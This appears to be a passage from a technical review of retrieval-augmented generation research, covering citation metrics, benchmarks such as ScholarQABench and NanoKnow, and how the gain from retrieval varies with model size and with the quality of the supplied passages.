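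Polzak and colleagues had people do a similar check, and kept a question only if studies carrying at least 75% of the weight in the review's analysis reported usable numbers. They also gave models the full text of a study when it was freely available. MedMeta supplies only abstracts, which often leave out the flaws that would lead a reviewer to discount a study.

The grading may also be biased, because o4-mini helps to grade its own answers and the other two judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 235B, grade models from their own families. To check the judges, nine people with medical or biological training scored conclusions for 20 of the meta-analyses. Their scores correlated with the judges' at 0.65 to 0.81. Individual scores are still imprecise. For MedGemma with gold abstracts, the judges' score should fall within about 1.5 points of the human score 95% of the time.

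Average scores are more reliable, but people scored the conclusions 0.10 to 0.31 points higher than the judges did. Ha and colleagues found none of these differences significant and call the bias negligible. But a test with 20 cases can easily miss a difference of that size, and Gemini's entire gain over its step-by-step score, 0.26, falls within that range. The check covered only Gemma and MedGemma in the step-by-step and gold conditions. It did not compare the judges with people on the negated abstracts or on answers from models in the judges' own families.

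### ScholarQABench

MedMeta's conclusions contain no citations, so its scores don't show whether a reader could trace a claim to a study. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) tests this with ScholarQABench, a collection of questions that researchers wrote about the scientific literature. One example from the instructions to question writers is how chronic inflammation contributes to colon cancer. No single paper covers all the mechanisms, so the system has to find, combine and cite several.

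The researchers also built OpenScholar, a system that searches 45 million open-access papers, drafts an answer, criticizes and revises it, and checks its citations. One version uses GPT-4o to write the answers, and another uses an 8-billion-parameter model they trained for the task.

#### Citation recall and precision

The citation scores follow a method from *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023). A program splits the answer into sentences, and a model trained to compare texts classifies each sentence as supported or unsupported by the cited passages.

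Citation recall is the share of sentences whose citations, taken together, fully support them. A sentence that needs a citation and has none counts as unsupported.

Citation precision is the share of citations that are useful. A citation isn't useful if its sentence isn't fully supported. It also isn't useful if the cited passage doesn't support the sentence by itself and the other citations would be enough without it.

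Suppose that a model writes four sentences about the migraine drug:

| Sentence | Reports cited | Supported? | Useful citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trial of 40 patients found that the drug halved attacks. | A | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Two larger trials found no benefit. | B, C | Yes, by both together | 2 of 2 |
| One of these had 900 patients. | A, B | Yes, by B alone | 1 of 2 |
| The drug can cause drowsiness. | C | No | 0 of 1 |

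Three of the four sentences are supported, so citation recall is 75%. Four of the six citations are useful, so precision is 67%. The usual summary is F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score here is 71%. The sentence about drowsiness lowers the score even though the sentence is true, and the one with the misprinted date would have raised it.

Neither measure shows whether the answer is complete. Gao and colleagues demonstrated this by using the first two sentences of the top search result as the answer and citing that result. The citation scores were almost perfect, but the answer missed much of what the question asked for. Evaluations therefore need a separate measure of content alongside citation scores.

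#### What retrieval adds

For 100 computer science questions, experts listed the points that a good answer should contain, and a model checks how many of them appear. The table shows this content score and citation F1 for three models:

| Model | Content, no documents | Content, ordinary retrieval | Content, OpenScholar | Citation F1, no documents | Citation F1, ordinary retrieval | Citation F1, OpenScholar |
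|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.9 | 46.7 | 51.1 | 0.0 | 26.1 | 47.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.9 | 48.5 | 52.5 | 0.0 | 24.5 | 45.9 |
| GPT-4o | 45.0 | 52.4 | 57.7 | 0.1 | 31.1 | 39.5 |

(In the OpenScholar columns, the first row is the specially trained version of Llama 3.1 8B.)

Ordinary retrieval raised the content scores by 4 to 7 points and citation F1 by 25 to 31. Without documents, the models named papers from memory, and 78% to 98% of those in computer science and biomedicine did not exist. When a paper did exist, its abstract usually did not support the claim.

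General qualities such as length, expertise, citations and quoted excerpts determine 40% of the content score. Some of the 4 to 7 points may therefore reflect the citations, and the gain in substance may be smaller. An experiment by Gao and colleagues with ChatGPT and ambiguous factual questions scored correctness and citations separately. The model included 40.4% of the listed answers when it had five passages and 38.3% when it wrote from memory and a program added citations afterwards. Citation recall was 73.6% in the first case and 26.7% in the second. An evaluator who scored only correctness would have concluded that the documents made little difference.

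Answers with better content don't always have more accurate citations. OpenScholar with GPT-4o has the highest content score in the table, but the two Llama versions of OpenScholar cite more accurately. Readers may not notice this difference in citations. Experts preferred the GPT-4o version's answers to ones written by other experts 70% of the time, and in a sample of 59 explanations for such choices, 29% mentioned coverage as a key factor and only 9% mentioned citations. The GPT-4o version's answers were 2.4 times as long as the experts', but when the researchers cut them to a similar length, the shortened answers still won or tied 75% of the time.

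ScholarQABench has no gold-document condition for these open questions, because nobody has listed all the papers that could support an answer. Unlike MedMeta, it therefore can't measure search quality separately from the model's use of the papers.

#### Newer results

In February 2026, Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) announced that the journal had accepted the OpenScholar paper. Later systems have overtaken it on citations. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) compares several systems on ScholarQABench's biology questions, with these citation F1 scores:

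| System | Collection searched | Biomedicine | Neuroscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar, 8B | OpenScholar's papers | 50.8 | 56.8 |
| OpenScholar, 70B | OpenScholar's papers | 55.9 | 63.1 |
| GLM-5 with BM25 | OpenScholar's papers | 67.0 | 68.5 |
| GLM-5 with Librarian | Europe PMC | 73.8 | 79.4 |

GLM-5 has roughly ten times as many parameters as the larger OpenScholar model, which probably explains much of its lead on the same papers. The model is the same in the last two rows, so the further gain of 7 to 11 points comes from the Librarian search system and the collection it uses.

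Citation scores can also improve without new papers. *Large Knowledge Model* (2026) describes a system that gives GPT-4o "reasoning graphs" along with the usual candidate papers. With the same papers, adding the graphs raised citation F1 by 5.3 points on the computer science questions.

#### Checking the citation scores

The original method can be too strict because it scores each sentence separately. A writer may put one citation after two sentences that both depend on it, and the program then marks the first as unsupported. ScholarQA-CS2, the successor to the computer science part, has a model identify the claims in each section and match them with their citations. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared this model's verdicts with those of experts on the same claims. The model and the experts agreed 69% of the time on citation recall and 75% on precision,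 and the model was usually more lenient.

In the new version, the judge can also give half credit for a source's title alone if it seems to fit the claim. Models without retrieval often give only titles, and they scored almost nothing for citations under the old method. Retrieval may therefore appear to add less under the new rules, even if the answers are the same.

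## Why do smaller models usually gain more from retrieval?

Smaller models store fewer facts, so without retrieval they miss more questions that a document could help them answer. This alone can produce larger gains, even if small models are no better than large ones at using documents. But very small models often gain little, and the largest models gain a lot when questions are about facts they haven't stored.

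### Exam questions and obscure facts

*RAG in the Wild* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with and without retrieval. For each question, a vector-based retriever supplied five passages from a 1.4-trillion-token collection of ten sources, including Wikipedia, medical papers, computer code and general web pages.

One of the six question sets Xu and colleagues used was MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions on subjects such as history, law and medicine. They report scores for four groups of subjects. The table shows the unweighted average of the four, with gains calculated before rounding.

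| Model | No documents (%) | With retrieval (%) | Points gained | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48.5 | 56.2 | 7.7 | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 61.7 | 8.2 | 18% |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.4 | 70.4 | 2.9 | 9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.4 | 72.9 | 2.5 | 8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.2 | 79.7 | 0.5 | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 75.7 | 75.3 | −0.3 | −1% |
| GPT-4o | 83.7 | 83.2 | −0.4 | −3% |

The gain from retrieval shrinks from about 8 points for the Llama models to slightly below zero for the GPT models, but it doesn't follow size exactly. Qwen3 4B has half as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B but gained only about a third as much, and it scored 14 points higher than the Llama model when neither had documents. A model's existing knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than its number of parameters.

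The contrast between models looks much larger on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, because Xu and colleagues report relative gains. They also counted the questions that a model got right only when the passages came from one particular source, but they give no such count for GPT-4o mini. Wikipedia was the most useful source by this count, even though they had removed questions written from its pages.

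| Model | Relative gain, all sources | Questions solved only with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 779% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3,299% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 398% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 338% | 23.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 232% | 24.0% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 16.3% |

Llama 3.1 8B had a relative gain of 3,299%, so it must have scored below 3% without documents. Dividing by such a small number produces most of the contrast between models. Llama 3.2 3B's relative gain was 22 times GPT-4o's, but it had only 1.4 times as many questions that it answered correctly only with Wikipedia. The five open models were almost level on this count.

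These counts aren't net gains, because they leave out answers that the models lost and questions that several sources could answer. They still suggest GPT-4o lacked many of the facts in SimpleQA. On MMLU, where it already knew most of the material, the documents didn't help.

The same pattern can appear within a single task. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health* (2026) describes a test in which models assign text to seven risk categories. The small GPT-4.1 nano was the only model whose recall, the share of true cases it identified, improved significantly in all seven. The larger models improved mainly in the categories where they had been weak.

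### One frontier model, two very different gains

*Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on inertial confinement fusion, in which a driver such as a laser compresses a fuel capsule until it ignites. Experts wrote 250 questions, most of which require an explanation, a calculation or a derivation. Each tested model made three attempts at each question, and three judge models scored the answers out of 100. In the retrieval runs, a research system (URSA or Open Deep Research) supplied evidence from the literature.

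| Model | No documents | URSA | Open Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 34.7 | 48.5 | 49.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 64.5 |

Gemma 4, the smaller model, gained about 14 points, while GPT-5.4's gain of about one point was not statistically significant. Even with documents, Gemma scored well below GPT-5.4 without them. GPT-5.4 was also one of the judges, but any bias towards its own answers should affect its scores in all three conditions. With only two models, the test can't separate the effect of size from that of other differences between them.

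GPT-5.4 gained far more on a test of professional rules. *ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) has 480 questions about 116 occupations, written by a largely automated process from the publications of regulators, licensing boards and professional associations. Without documents, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 62.4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, GPT-5.4 60.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 58.7%. With web search, these frontier models scored about 78–80%. When they had to answer without seeing options, they scored 51–54% without search and about 71–73% with it.

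GPT-5.4 gained about one point from search on fusion and 18 to 20 on ORQA. The search tools differed, but the questions probably explain most of the contrast. ORQA asks for details that are hard to remember but easy to look up, such as the permitted concentration of anaesthetic gas in a veterinary workplace, or what flight attendants are paid under an airline's labour agreement when a delayed flight has to board again. Krishnan and colleagues had also removed questions that three cheaper models all answered correctly from memory, which left more room for search to raise scores.

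### Why small models lack rare facts

Two studies from 2022 found that a model's ability to recall a fact depends on how common the fact is. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many documents in a model's training text were relevant to a question. For a question about where Dante was born, their program looks for documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The method is rough, since only about 60% of the matching documents they sampled contained relevant information, but it works on terabytes of text.

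BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, it was over four times as accurate as the 560-million-parameter version, so the small model lacked many common facts as well as rare ones.

Kandpal and colleagues made two further checks to see whether questions about rare facts were simply harder. People who could read the relevant text did best on these questions, the opposite of the models' pattern. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but barely changed on questions with few, because the first model had seldom answered those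 correctly either.

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) turned facts from the Wikidata database into a set of questions called PopQA and calculated how popular each subject was. According to *CoLoTa* (2025), they found that models are worse at memorizing facts about obscure subjects. Mallen and colleagues therefore studied systems that decide for each question whether to retrieve documents.

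Making models larger helps with rare facts, but slowly. Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its size. Extending that trend, they estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters, over 5,000 times as many as the largest BLOOM, to do well on such questions. The estimate assumes future models would learn no more efficiently than BLOOM, and it now looks too pessimistic. In the tests by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the Wikipedia facts. Rare facts are still a weakness, however, and *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), describes persistent failures on specialized, cultural and time-dependent knowledge despite larger models.

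Retrieval makes accuracy depend less on how often a fact appeared in the training data, because a model that has the right document doesn't need to have seen the fact often. A smaller model has more facts to look up, so it can gain more than a larger model that uses documents equally well.

### NanoKnow: sorting questions by what a model has read

Most developers don't publish their models' training text, so researchers usually have to guess which facts it contains. *NanoKnow* avoids this problem by using nanochat, a family of small models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of 97 million educational web documents.

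The researchers took 3,610 questions from Natural Questions and 10,570 from SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia, and sorted them in three steps:

1. BM25 finds the 100 documents in the training text that best match the question.
2. A program keeps the documents that contain a listed answer.
3. A language model, Qwen3-8B, reads the text around the answer and rejects coincidences.

The third step matters for a question such as who won last year's women's college basketball championship. The answer is South Carolina, but a document that mentions another team's loss to South Carolina doesn't help. A question is "supported" if at least one document passes all three steps, as was the case for 66% of the Natural Questions items and 71% of the SQuAD ones. On the remaining questions, a 1.9-billion-parameter model without documents scored 0.8% and 1.5%, so this method seems to have missed few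 answers that the model had learned.

#### Frequency

The number of documents that pass the third step gives a rough estimate of how often the answer appeared in the model's training data. The researchers compared questions with 1–5, 6–20, 21–50 and more than 50 such documents. Without documents in the prompt, the larger models were more than twice as accurate on the most frequent answers as on the rarest.

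They then gave the models about 200 words from a training document that contained the answer. Accuracy still rose with frequency, but less steeply, especially on SQuAD, so the passage made up for some of the disadvantage of rare facts.

The models with 561 million parameters showed no clear effect of frequency. The researchers suggest that such small models lack the capacity to memorize. But these models rarely answered correctly even when the prompt contained the answer, so they may also have failed to express facts they had stored.

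#### Size

The table shows the average scores a judge model gave on the supported Natural Questions items. The ratio, which *NanoKnow* reports, is the score with the passage divided by the score without it.

| Parameters | No documents | With passage | Points gained | Ratio | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 561 million | 0.9% | 1.9% | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1% |
| 1.9 billion | 22.5% | 48.4% | 25.9 | 2.1 | 33% |
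| 2.2 billion | 27.7% | 52.4% | 24.7 | 1.9 | 34% |

The researchers conclude from the falling ratio that smaller models benefit more. But the smallest models gained one point and still got 98% of the questions wrong, while the other two sizes gained about 25 points each.

Even the smallest models' advantage in ratio depends on how the results are averaged. The researchers tested several versions of each size, and their published figures match the average of the versions' separate ratios. On SQuAD, this method gives the smallest size a ratio of 4.4, mainly because one version rose from 0.2% to 1.9%. Averaging the scores before dividing gives about 2.5, below the 3.2 of the 1.9-billion-parameter models. On Natural Questions, it lowers the smallest size's ratio from 2.4 to 2.1, level with the middle size.

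#### Stored knowledge still helps

The researchers also gave the models the original SQuAD passage for every question, supported or unsupported. The larger models still scored four to six points higher on the supported ones. A model may find a fact in a document more easily if the fact appeared in its training data. Supported questions may also be about more familiar subjects and easier to read. Either way, a larger model's stored knowledge can raise its score with documents as well as without them.

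### Can documents replace parameters?

NanoKnow compares only three model sizes. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, and varied both the amount of training text and the size of the retrieval collection. The training text ranged from 1 to 150 tokens per parameter, with a maximum of 100 billion tokens. The retrieval collection had up to 20 billion tokens, and each prompt included five passages from it.

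Their main measure is the perplexity of the correct answer, which is lower when the model gives that answer a higher probability. They fitted this relation to the results:

L = A·n^(−α) + B·d^(−β) + L₀ − C·n^(−δ)·s^(−ζ)·log(1 + η·r)

Here L is the predicted loss, n is the number of parameters, d the number of training tokens and r the number of tokens in the collection, with n, d and r in billions. The number of training tokens per parameter determines s. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. The first three terms give the predicted loss without retrieval, which falls toward the floor L₀ as model size and training increase. The last term is the benefit of retrieval.

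The constant δ determines how the benefit changes with model size. When δ is positive, smaller models benefit more. It was positive on seven of nine benchmarks, and the two exceptions, CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, depend heavily on everyday reasoning. On Natural Questions δ was 0.604, so a model one tenth the size would get about four times the reduction in perplexity (10^0.604 ≈ 4) if the collection and the training per parameter stayed the same.

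Because of the logarithm, enlarging the collection soon brings diminishing returns. Singh and colleagues found that a collection with as many tokens as the model has parameters typically provided 91% of the largest improvement they observed. Documents can therefore make up for some missing parameters, but a small model won't match a large one just by adding more of them.

Retrieval can also replace training text. Once a model had seen about five training tokens per parameter, a token in the collection reduced the loss by as much as several more training tokens would have. But turning the largest collection into vectors for the index took about 12 times as much computation as training the 30-million-parameter model, and about a quarter as much as training the 3-billion-parameter one.

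*Less LLM, More Documents* (Ning, Kong and colleagues, 2025) measured the trade-off between model size and the number of documents available for retrieval. It tested five Qwen3 models on web collections of 22 million to 264 million documents. On Natural Questions, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 29.9% with a collection four times the size of the smallest, while the 4-billion-parameter model scored 28.5% with the smallest. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 34.4% when it had the larger collection too, so a small model can overtake a larger one this way only if the larger one doesn't get the same documents.

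#### The pattern reverses when accuracy is the measure

Singh and colleagues repeated the fit on the six multiple-choice benchmarks where they could use accuracy instead of perplexity. This time δ was negative on all six, so the larger models gained more.

The two measures can differ on which model gains more from retrieval. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 1% and a wrong answer 2%, and passages about the topic raise these to 5% and 8%. The correct answer is now five times as likely, which greatly reduces its perplexity, but the model still chooses the wrong one. A larger model might go from 20% and 22% to 40% and 25%. The correct answer is only twice as likely, but the model now chooses it. Singh and colleagues found this pattern in their results, where retrieval increased the probability of the correct answer most in small models but improved its position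 against the alternatives most in large ones.

This seems to conflict with the MMLU results of Xu and colleagues, where larger models gained less accuracy. The results probably differ because the two studies cover different model sizes. The largest model that Singh and colleagues trained has about as many parameters as the smallest one that Xu and colleagues tested. Accuracy gains may rise with size as models get better at using a passage, then fall as models can answer more of the questions without one. NanoKnow's jump from one point to 26 fits the rise. The Qwen2.5 models in OKBench's multiple-choice test show both the rise and the fall. The gold article added 27 points for the model with half a billion parameters, 49 for the one with 1.5 billion and 40 for the one with 72 billion.

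### Could something else explain the pattern?

A high closed-book score leaves less room for improvement, but that doesn't fully explain the smaller gains. GPT-5.4 could have gained up to 37 points on the fusion questions but gained only about one. On MMLU, documents removed 15–18% of the Llama models' errors but only 2% of Qwen3 32B's.

A strong model's remaining errors may be hard to correct with documents. On the fusion test's numerical questions, the judges found critical errors in 58–71% of answers, depending on the model. A model can be given a paper with the right equation and still apply it incorrectly. The search may also have missed useful documents. When Xu and colleagues used a second model to choose the best five of 30 passages, the gains on MMLU hardly changed, but this step couldn't recover anything missing from the 30.

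Large models may also have memorized the benchmarks. This could exaggerate the difference between small and large models on MMLU, which has been public for years. Memorization is a less likely explanation on the fusion test, whose questions are new and available only on request.

Krishnan and colleagues checked for a related problem in ORQA by comparing each model's scores on questions whose sources appeared before and after its training ended. Of the 15 models, 14 did at least as well on the later questions, which memorized text can't explain. But the researchers could date the sources of only 219 of the 480 questions, and only three of those 219 had sources late enough to test GPT-5.4.

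A third possibility is that the collection repeats text a large model was already trained on. Singh and colleagues tested this by comparing a collection of new text with one made from the model's own training text. For models with 728 million to 3 billion parameters, the repeated text provided 72–92% of the benefit of the new text. NanoKnow's passages also came from the training text and still raised the scores of its larger models by about 25 points, so a model cannot always recall a document it was trained on.

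Neither study included a model with more than 3 billion parameters. A much larger model retains more of its training text, so repeated text should add less to its score. Stored knowledge, the main cause, would explain that smaller gain without a separate effect of repetition.

### Do small models use documents better?

A larger gain from retrieval would be evidence of greater skill at using sources only if the models did equally well without documents. The fairest test would use questions that both models repeatedly get wrong without documents, and give both the same passages containing the answers.

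Ning and colleagues came close to such a test. They took the Natural Questions items that each model had missed without documents and counted how many it got right with retrieval. With the smallest collection, the five models answered between 16.2% and 20.6% of these questions correctly, although the largest had over 20 times as many parameters as the smallest. The differences were small, but each model was tested on its own set of missed questions.

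Ning and colleagues also divided this success rate by the share of questions for which the retrieved text contained a listed answer. The resulting "utilization ratio" was highest, at about 42%, for the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and lower for the one with 14 billion. They conclude that medium-sized models can sometimes use retrieved text more efficiently than larger ones.

The ratio may be too low for the largest model. The success rate covers only the questions that a model missed, while the share of retrieved texts with an answer covers all the questions. The questions that a large model misses are probably about rarer facts, which are also harder to find. Suppose the retrieved text contains the answer to 50% of all questions but to only 40% of those the large model missed. If the model gets 18% of its missed questions right with retrieval, its published ratio would be 18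 / 50 = 36%, but the fairer figure would be 18 / 40 = 45%, a difference that could reverse the ranking.

Models started closer to equal on OKBench's open-ended questions, because they could answer few of them from memory. When given the gold article, the largest Qwen2.5 model gained more than the smallest (77.1 points versus 66.4), just as Gemma 3 27B gained more than Gemma 3 1B.

None of these results shows that small models use documents better than larger ones, and the smallest models seem to use them worse. Pandey found that models with fewer than 7 billion parameters usually failed to give the right answer even when the passages contained it.

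## Can small models use the documents they are given?

The strongest evidence that small models can't use the documents they are given comes from Pandey (March 2026), who tested five models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters. Half of the 1,000 questions came from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA. Pandey used four conditions: no documents, passages from BM25, passages from a vector-based retriever, and a gold condition in which a program supplied a passage containing a listed answer. The program found such a passage for 756 questions, and the main results cover only those.

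The table shows how four of the models did (in %). A question is "known" if the model answered it correctly without documents. "Retrieved" refers to the vector-based retriever.

| Model | Known | Unknown answers acquired, retrieved | Unknown answers acquired, gold | Known answers kept, retrieved | Known answers kept, gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 360M | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 9.0 | 4.6 | 10.0 | 36.0 | 43.0 |
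| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.6 | 6.2 | 12.8 | 46.4 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.5 | 8.0 | 14.6 | 48.8 | 58.4 |

Even with a gold passage, the 7B model answered only 14.6% of the questions it had missed alone, and it lost about 42% of the answers it had known. With retrieved passages it lost 51.2% of them, so the net result is:

0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = 6.5 − 9.5 ≈ −3 points

To break even, the model would have had to acquire 11.6% of the unknown answers instead of 8.0%.

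Pandey concludes that retrieval usually makes models of this size worse because they can't use what they retrieve. But the same calculation with gold passages gives gains of 4.0 points for the 1.5B model, 4.9 for the 3B and 4.2 for the 7B, so the losses depend on the search. The collection searched held only about 2% of English Wikipedia, and the top five results contained a listed answer for only about a quarter of the questions.

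Poor search doesn't explain everything, though. In a pilot with 200 questions, Pandey separately examined those whose retrieved passages contained a listed answer. Qwen2.5 3B answered 37.1% of these correctly without the passages and 27.1% with them. Telling the model to use the passages only if they helped raised its accuracy with them to just 28.6%. The percentages imply about 70 questions, so the drop amounts to seven answers, but a model that can use the passages should have done better with them.

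### Did the gold passages answer the questions?

One test question asks which country the Jutland Peninsula is in. A passage about Danish football that mentions "Denmark" could have served as the gold passage, even though it doesn't answer the question, because the program looked only for the answer's text. *NanoKnow* used a language model to check matches of this kind, and about a tenth of the matched Natural Questions items failed.

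The share is probably much higher in Pandey's test. A 2% sample of Wikipedia will lack the most relevant article for most questions, but the program found a match for 75.6% of them. The vector-based retriever found a listed answer in its top 20 results for only about 34%. So for more than half of the 756 questions, the retriever did not rank the gold passage in its top 20. Pandey repeated the analysis without the lowest-scoring 15% of gold passages, and no model's score moved by more than a point. But if half the passages are doubtful, that check dropped too few of them to settle the matter.

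Weak passages would also change how to interpret the errors. In 61% of the 7B model's failures, the answer had no meaningful overlap with the passage, which Pandey takes as a sign that the model ignored it. Another 24% were refusals. When asked who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*, the 3B model replied that it couldn't tell from the context, although the passage contained Andrew Lloyd Webber's name. If the passage named him without saying he wrote the music, the refusal was correct.

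In HotpotQA, a single 100-word passage may contain only one of the facts that a question requires. Xia points out that isolated evidence can also lack neighbouring sentences or alternative names that a reader needs. However, the 7B model acquired more answers on HotpotQA (16.9%) than on Natural Questions (12.5%), so missing facts can't be the main reason for its low average.

Exact-match scoring marked some correct but wordy answers as wrong, and accepting them would raise the 7B model's score from 14.6% to about 21%. The same rule can exaggerate how often a passage makes a model lose an answer it knew, because a model that answers "1889" from memory but puts the same answer in a full sentence when given a passage appears to have lost it. Some of the other losses may also be false, since a single closed-book run determined which answers counted as known.

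The four models in the table ran in compressed form, with each weight stored in about 4 bits instead of the usual 16. Compression saves memory but can make a model less accurate. Pandey also ran Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits on 200 questions, and its score fell from 24.0% to between 16.5% and 17.5% with retrieval. Retrieval can therefore lower a model's score even without compression. But Llama never received gold passages, so the experiment can't show whether compression made the other models worse at reading them.

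### Why do other tests show better reading?

Qwen2.5 1.5B acquired 10% of the unknown answers in this test, but it scored 85.5% on OKBench's open-ended questions when it had the gold article. Models with at least 3 to 4 billion parameters scored 90–95% on the multiple-choice version. Li and colleagues scored the open-ended answers strictly, so lenient scoring probably explains little of the difference. The documents are a likelier cause, because a question generated from a news article has its answer in that article, usually in one place and in similar words.

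In *NanoKnow*, the choice between two passages that both contained the answer changed accuracy by about 20 points. Models with 1.9 and 2.2 billion parameters answered 54–59% of the supported SQuAD questions correctly when they were given a passage from their training text. They answered 74–78% correctly when they were given the original SQuAD passage, from which people had written the question.

Ning and colleagues' study is the closest match to Pandey's design. They also used Natural Questions, exact match and questions that the models had missed without retrieved texts. Their 1.7B and 4B models used about 42% of the retrieved texts that contained an answer, while Pandey's 7B model managed 12.5% on the same dataset with a gold passage every time. Ning and colleagues searched a far larger collection, so the passages with an answer were more likely to be on topic. They also used the newer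 Qwen3 models, in versions without instruction training, which may account for part of the difference.

A direct test would give Pandey's models the passages that human annotators linked to these same questions. If the 7B model still answered only 15–20% correctly, the claim that it can't use documents would be much stronger. Pandey's experiment shows only that small models do badly with passages that merely contain the answer's text, and that such passages can make them miss questions they would otherwise get right.

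### Is there a minimum size?

Large models rarely have trouble finding a single fact. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), a test on long documents, GPT-5 answered every one-step question correctly at every length. For small models, Pandey suggests a threshold of about a billion parameters, because the 360-million-parameter model produced incoherent text. *NanoKnow* seems to support this. When given the original passage, its 561-million-parameter models answered 4–8% of the supported SQuAD questions, at most a tenth of the share that its 1.9-billion-parameter models answered.

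But Qwen2.5 0.5B, which is slightly smaller, scored 70.9% on OKBench's open-ended questions when given the gold article. Half a billion parameters can be enough to find a fact in a news story. Qwen was trained on far more text than the *NanoKnow* models, which is probably why it extracts answers from documents so much better at a similar size.

Among larger models too, the family can matter more than the size. Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, gave five models 100 yes/no/maybe questions about medical research. They chose questions for which a judge model had found the retrieved abstracts sufficient. These are the results with BM25:

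| Model | No documents (%) | With abstracts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41 | 66 |
| Mistral 7B | 46 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38 | 35 |

With 100 questions, the changes of three to five points could be due to chance. The Llama models' gains of 17 and 25 points are much less likely to be, and making the Qwen model ten times larger didn't produce a similar gain. Apart from the 360M model, every model that Pandey tested with gold passages belongs to the Qwen2.5 family, so traits specific to that family may have shaped the results.

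Qwen2.5 did well on OKBench, however, so the family isn't bad at reading in general. The medical questions require the model to judge what a study's findings imply, while the news questions ask for a name, date or number that it can copy. *Noēsis* (2026) describes a system that makes the task even easier by working out the answer in advance and putting it in the prompt, so the model only has to report it. Under these conditions a 2-billion-parameter model reached what the paper calls factual parity. A minimum model size therefore only makes sense for a particular task and type of training.

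### Training small models to use passages

A developer can also train a model for this task. Each training example contains a question, passages and an answer based on them, and the passages can include distractors so that the model learns to ignore them. Pandey recommends this kind of fine-tuning for small models, because their ordinary instruction training does not seem to be enough.

Training small models to answer from supplied sources may have a large effect. *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) describes earlier results for Pleias-RAG, a pair of models with 350 million and 1 billion parameters trained for this purpose. On HotpotQA and another multi-step set, they outperformed most models with fewer than 4 billion parameters and were competitive with Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The smaller one is about the size of the SmolLM2 model that answered no questions correctly when given passages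 in Pandey's test. If a 350-million-parameter model can compete with one of 7 billion, the specialised training has roughly the same effect on this task as a twentyfold increase in size.

That estimate comes from comparing models that also differ in their general training. It may not carry over to other tasks, because a model trained on multi-step questions with supplied passages has practised the test's format. A better experiment would compare one model before and after that training, on new kinds of questions and sources.

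Other work supports the same conclusion but does not establish the size of the effect. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026), a study of questions about research papers, found that fine-tuning made small models more reliable when they had several documents or partly irrelevant ones. *Models for minimalist RAG* presents its own 1-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of supplying examples to imitate. According to *Noēsis*, this model began to attribute its answers to sources as a by-product of the training.

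### When do models abandon a correct answer?

Pandey's models lost many correct answers when they were given passages, and larger models do too. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. Without documents, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and Llama 49. Both models then answered the questions again with three passages, which were "clean" extracts from Wikipedia, false explanations written by Llama, or a mixture of the two. The table shows, for each model, the share of the answers it had right without documents that it then lost.

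| Passages | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Three clean | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| Two clean, one false | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| One clean, two false | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| Three false | 56.8% | 56.3% |

When asked how many neurons the human brain has, one model correctly answered about 86 billion without any passages and with clean ones, but answered 97 billion when two or three of the passages were false. On another question, a model still correctly said that Harvard is older than Newton's laws of motion when all three passages were false.

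Most of the losses occurred before any false passage appeared. Replacing all three clean passages with false ones added only 19 points to the loss for GPT-4o and 15 for Llama. One reason may be that the clean passages were not always useful. Yigit-Sert found them with BM25, using the question and the correct answer as the query, and kept the first three or four sentences of each. Nobody checked whether those sentences answered the question.

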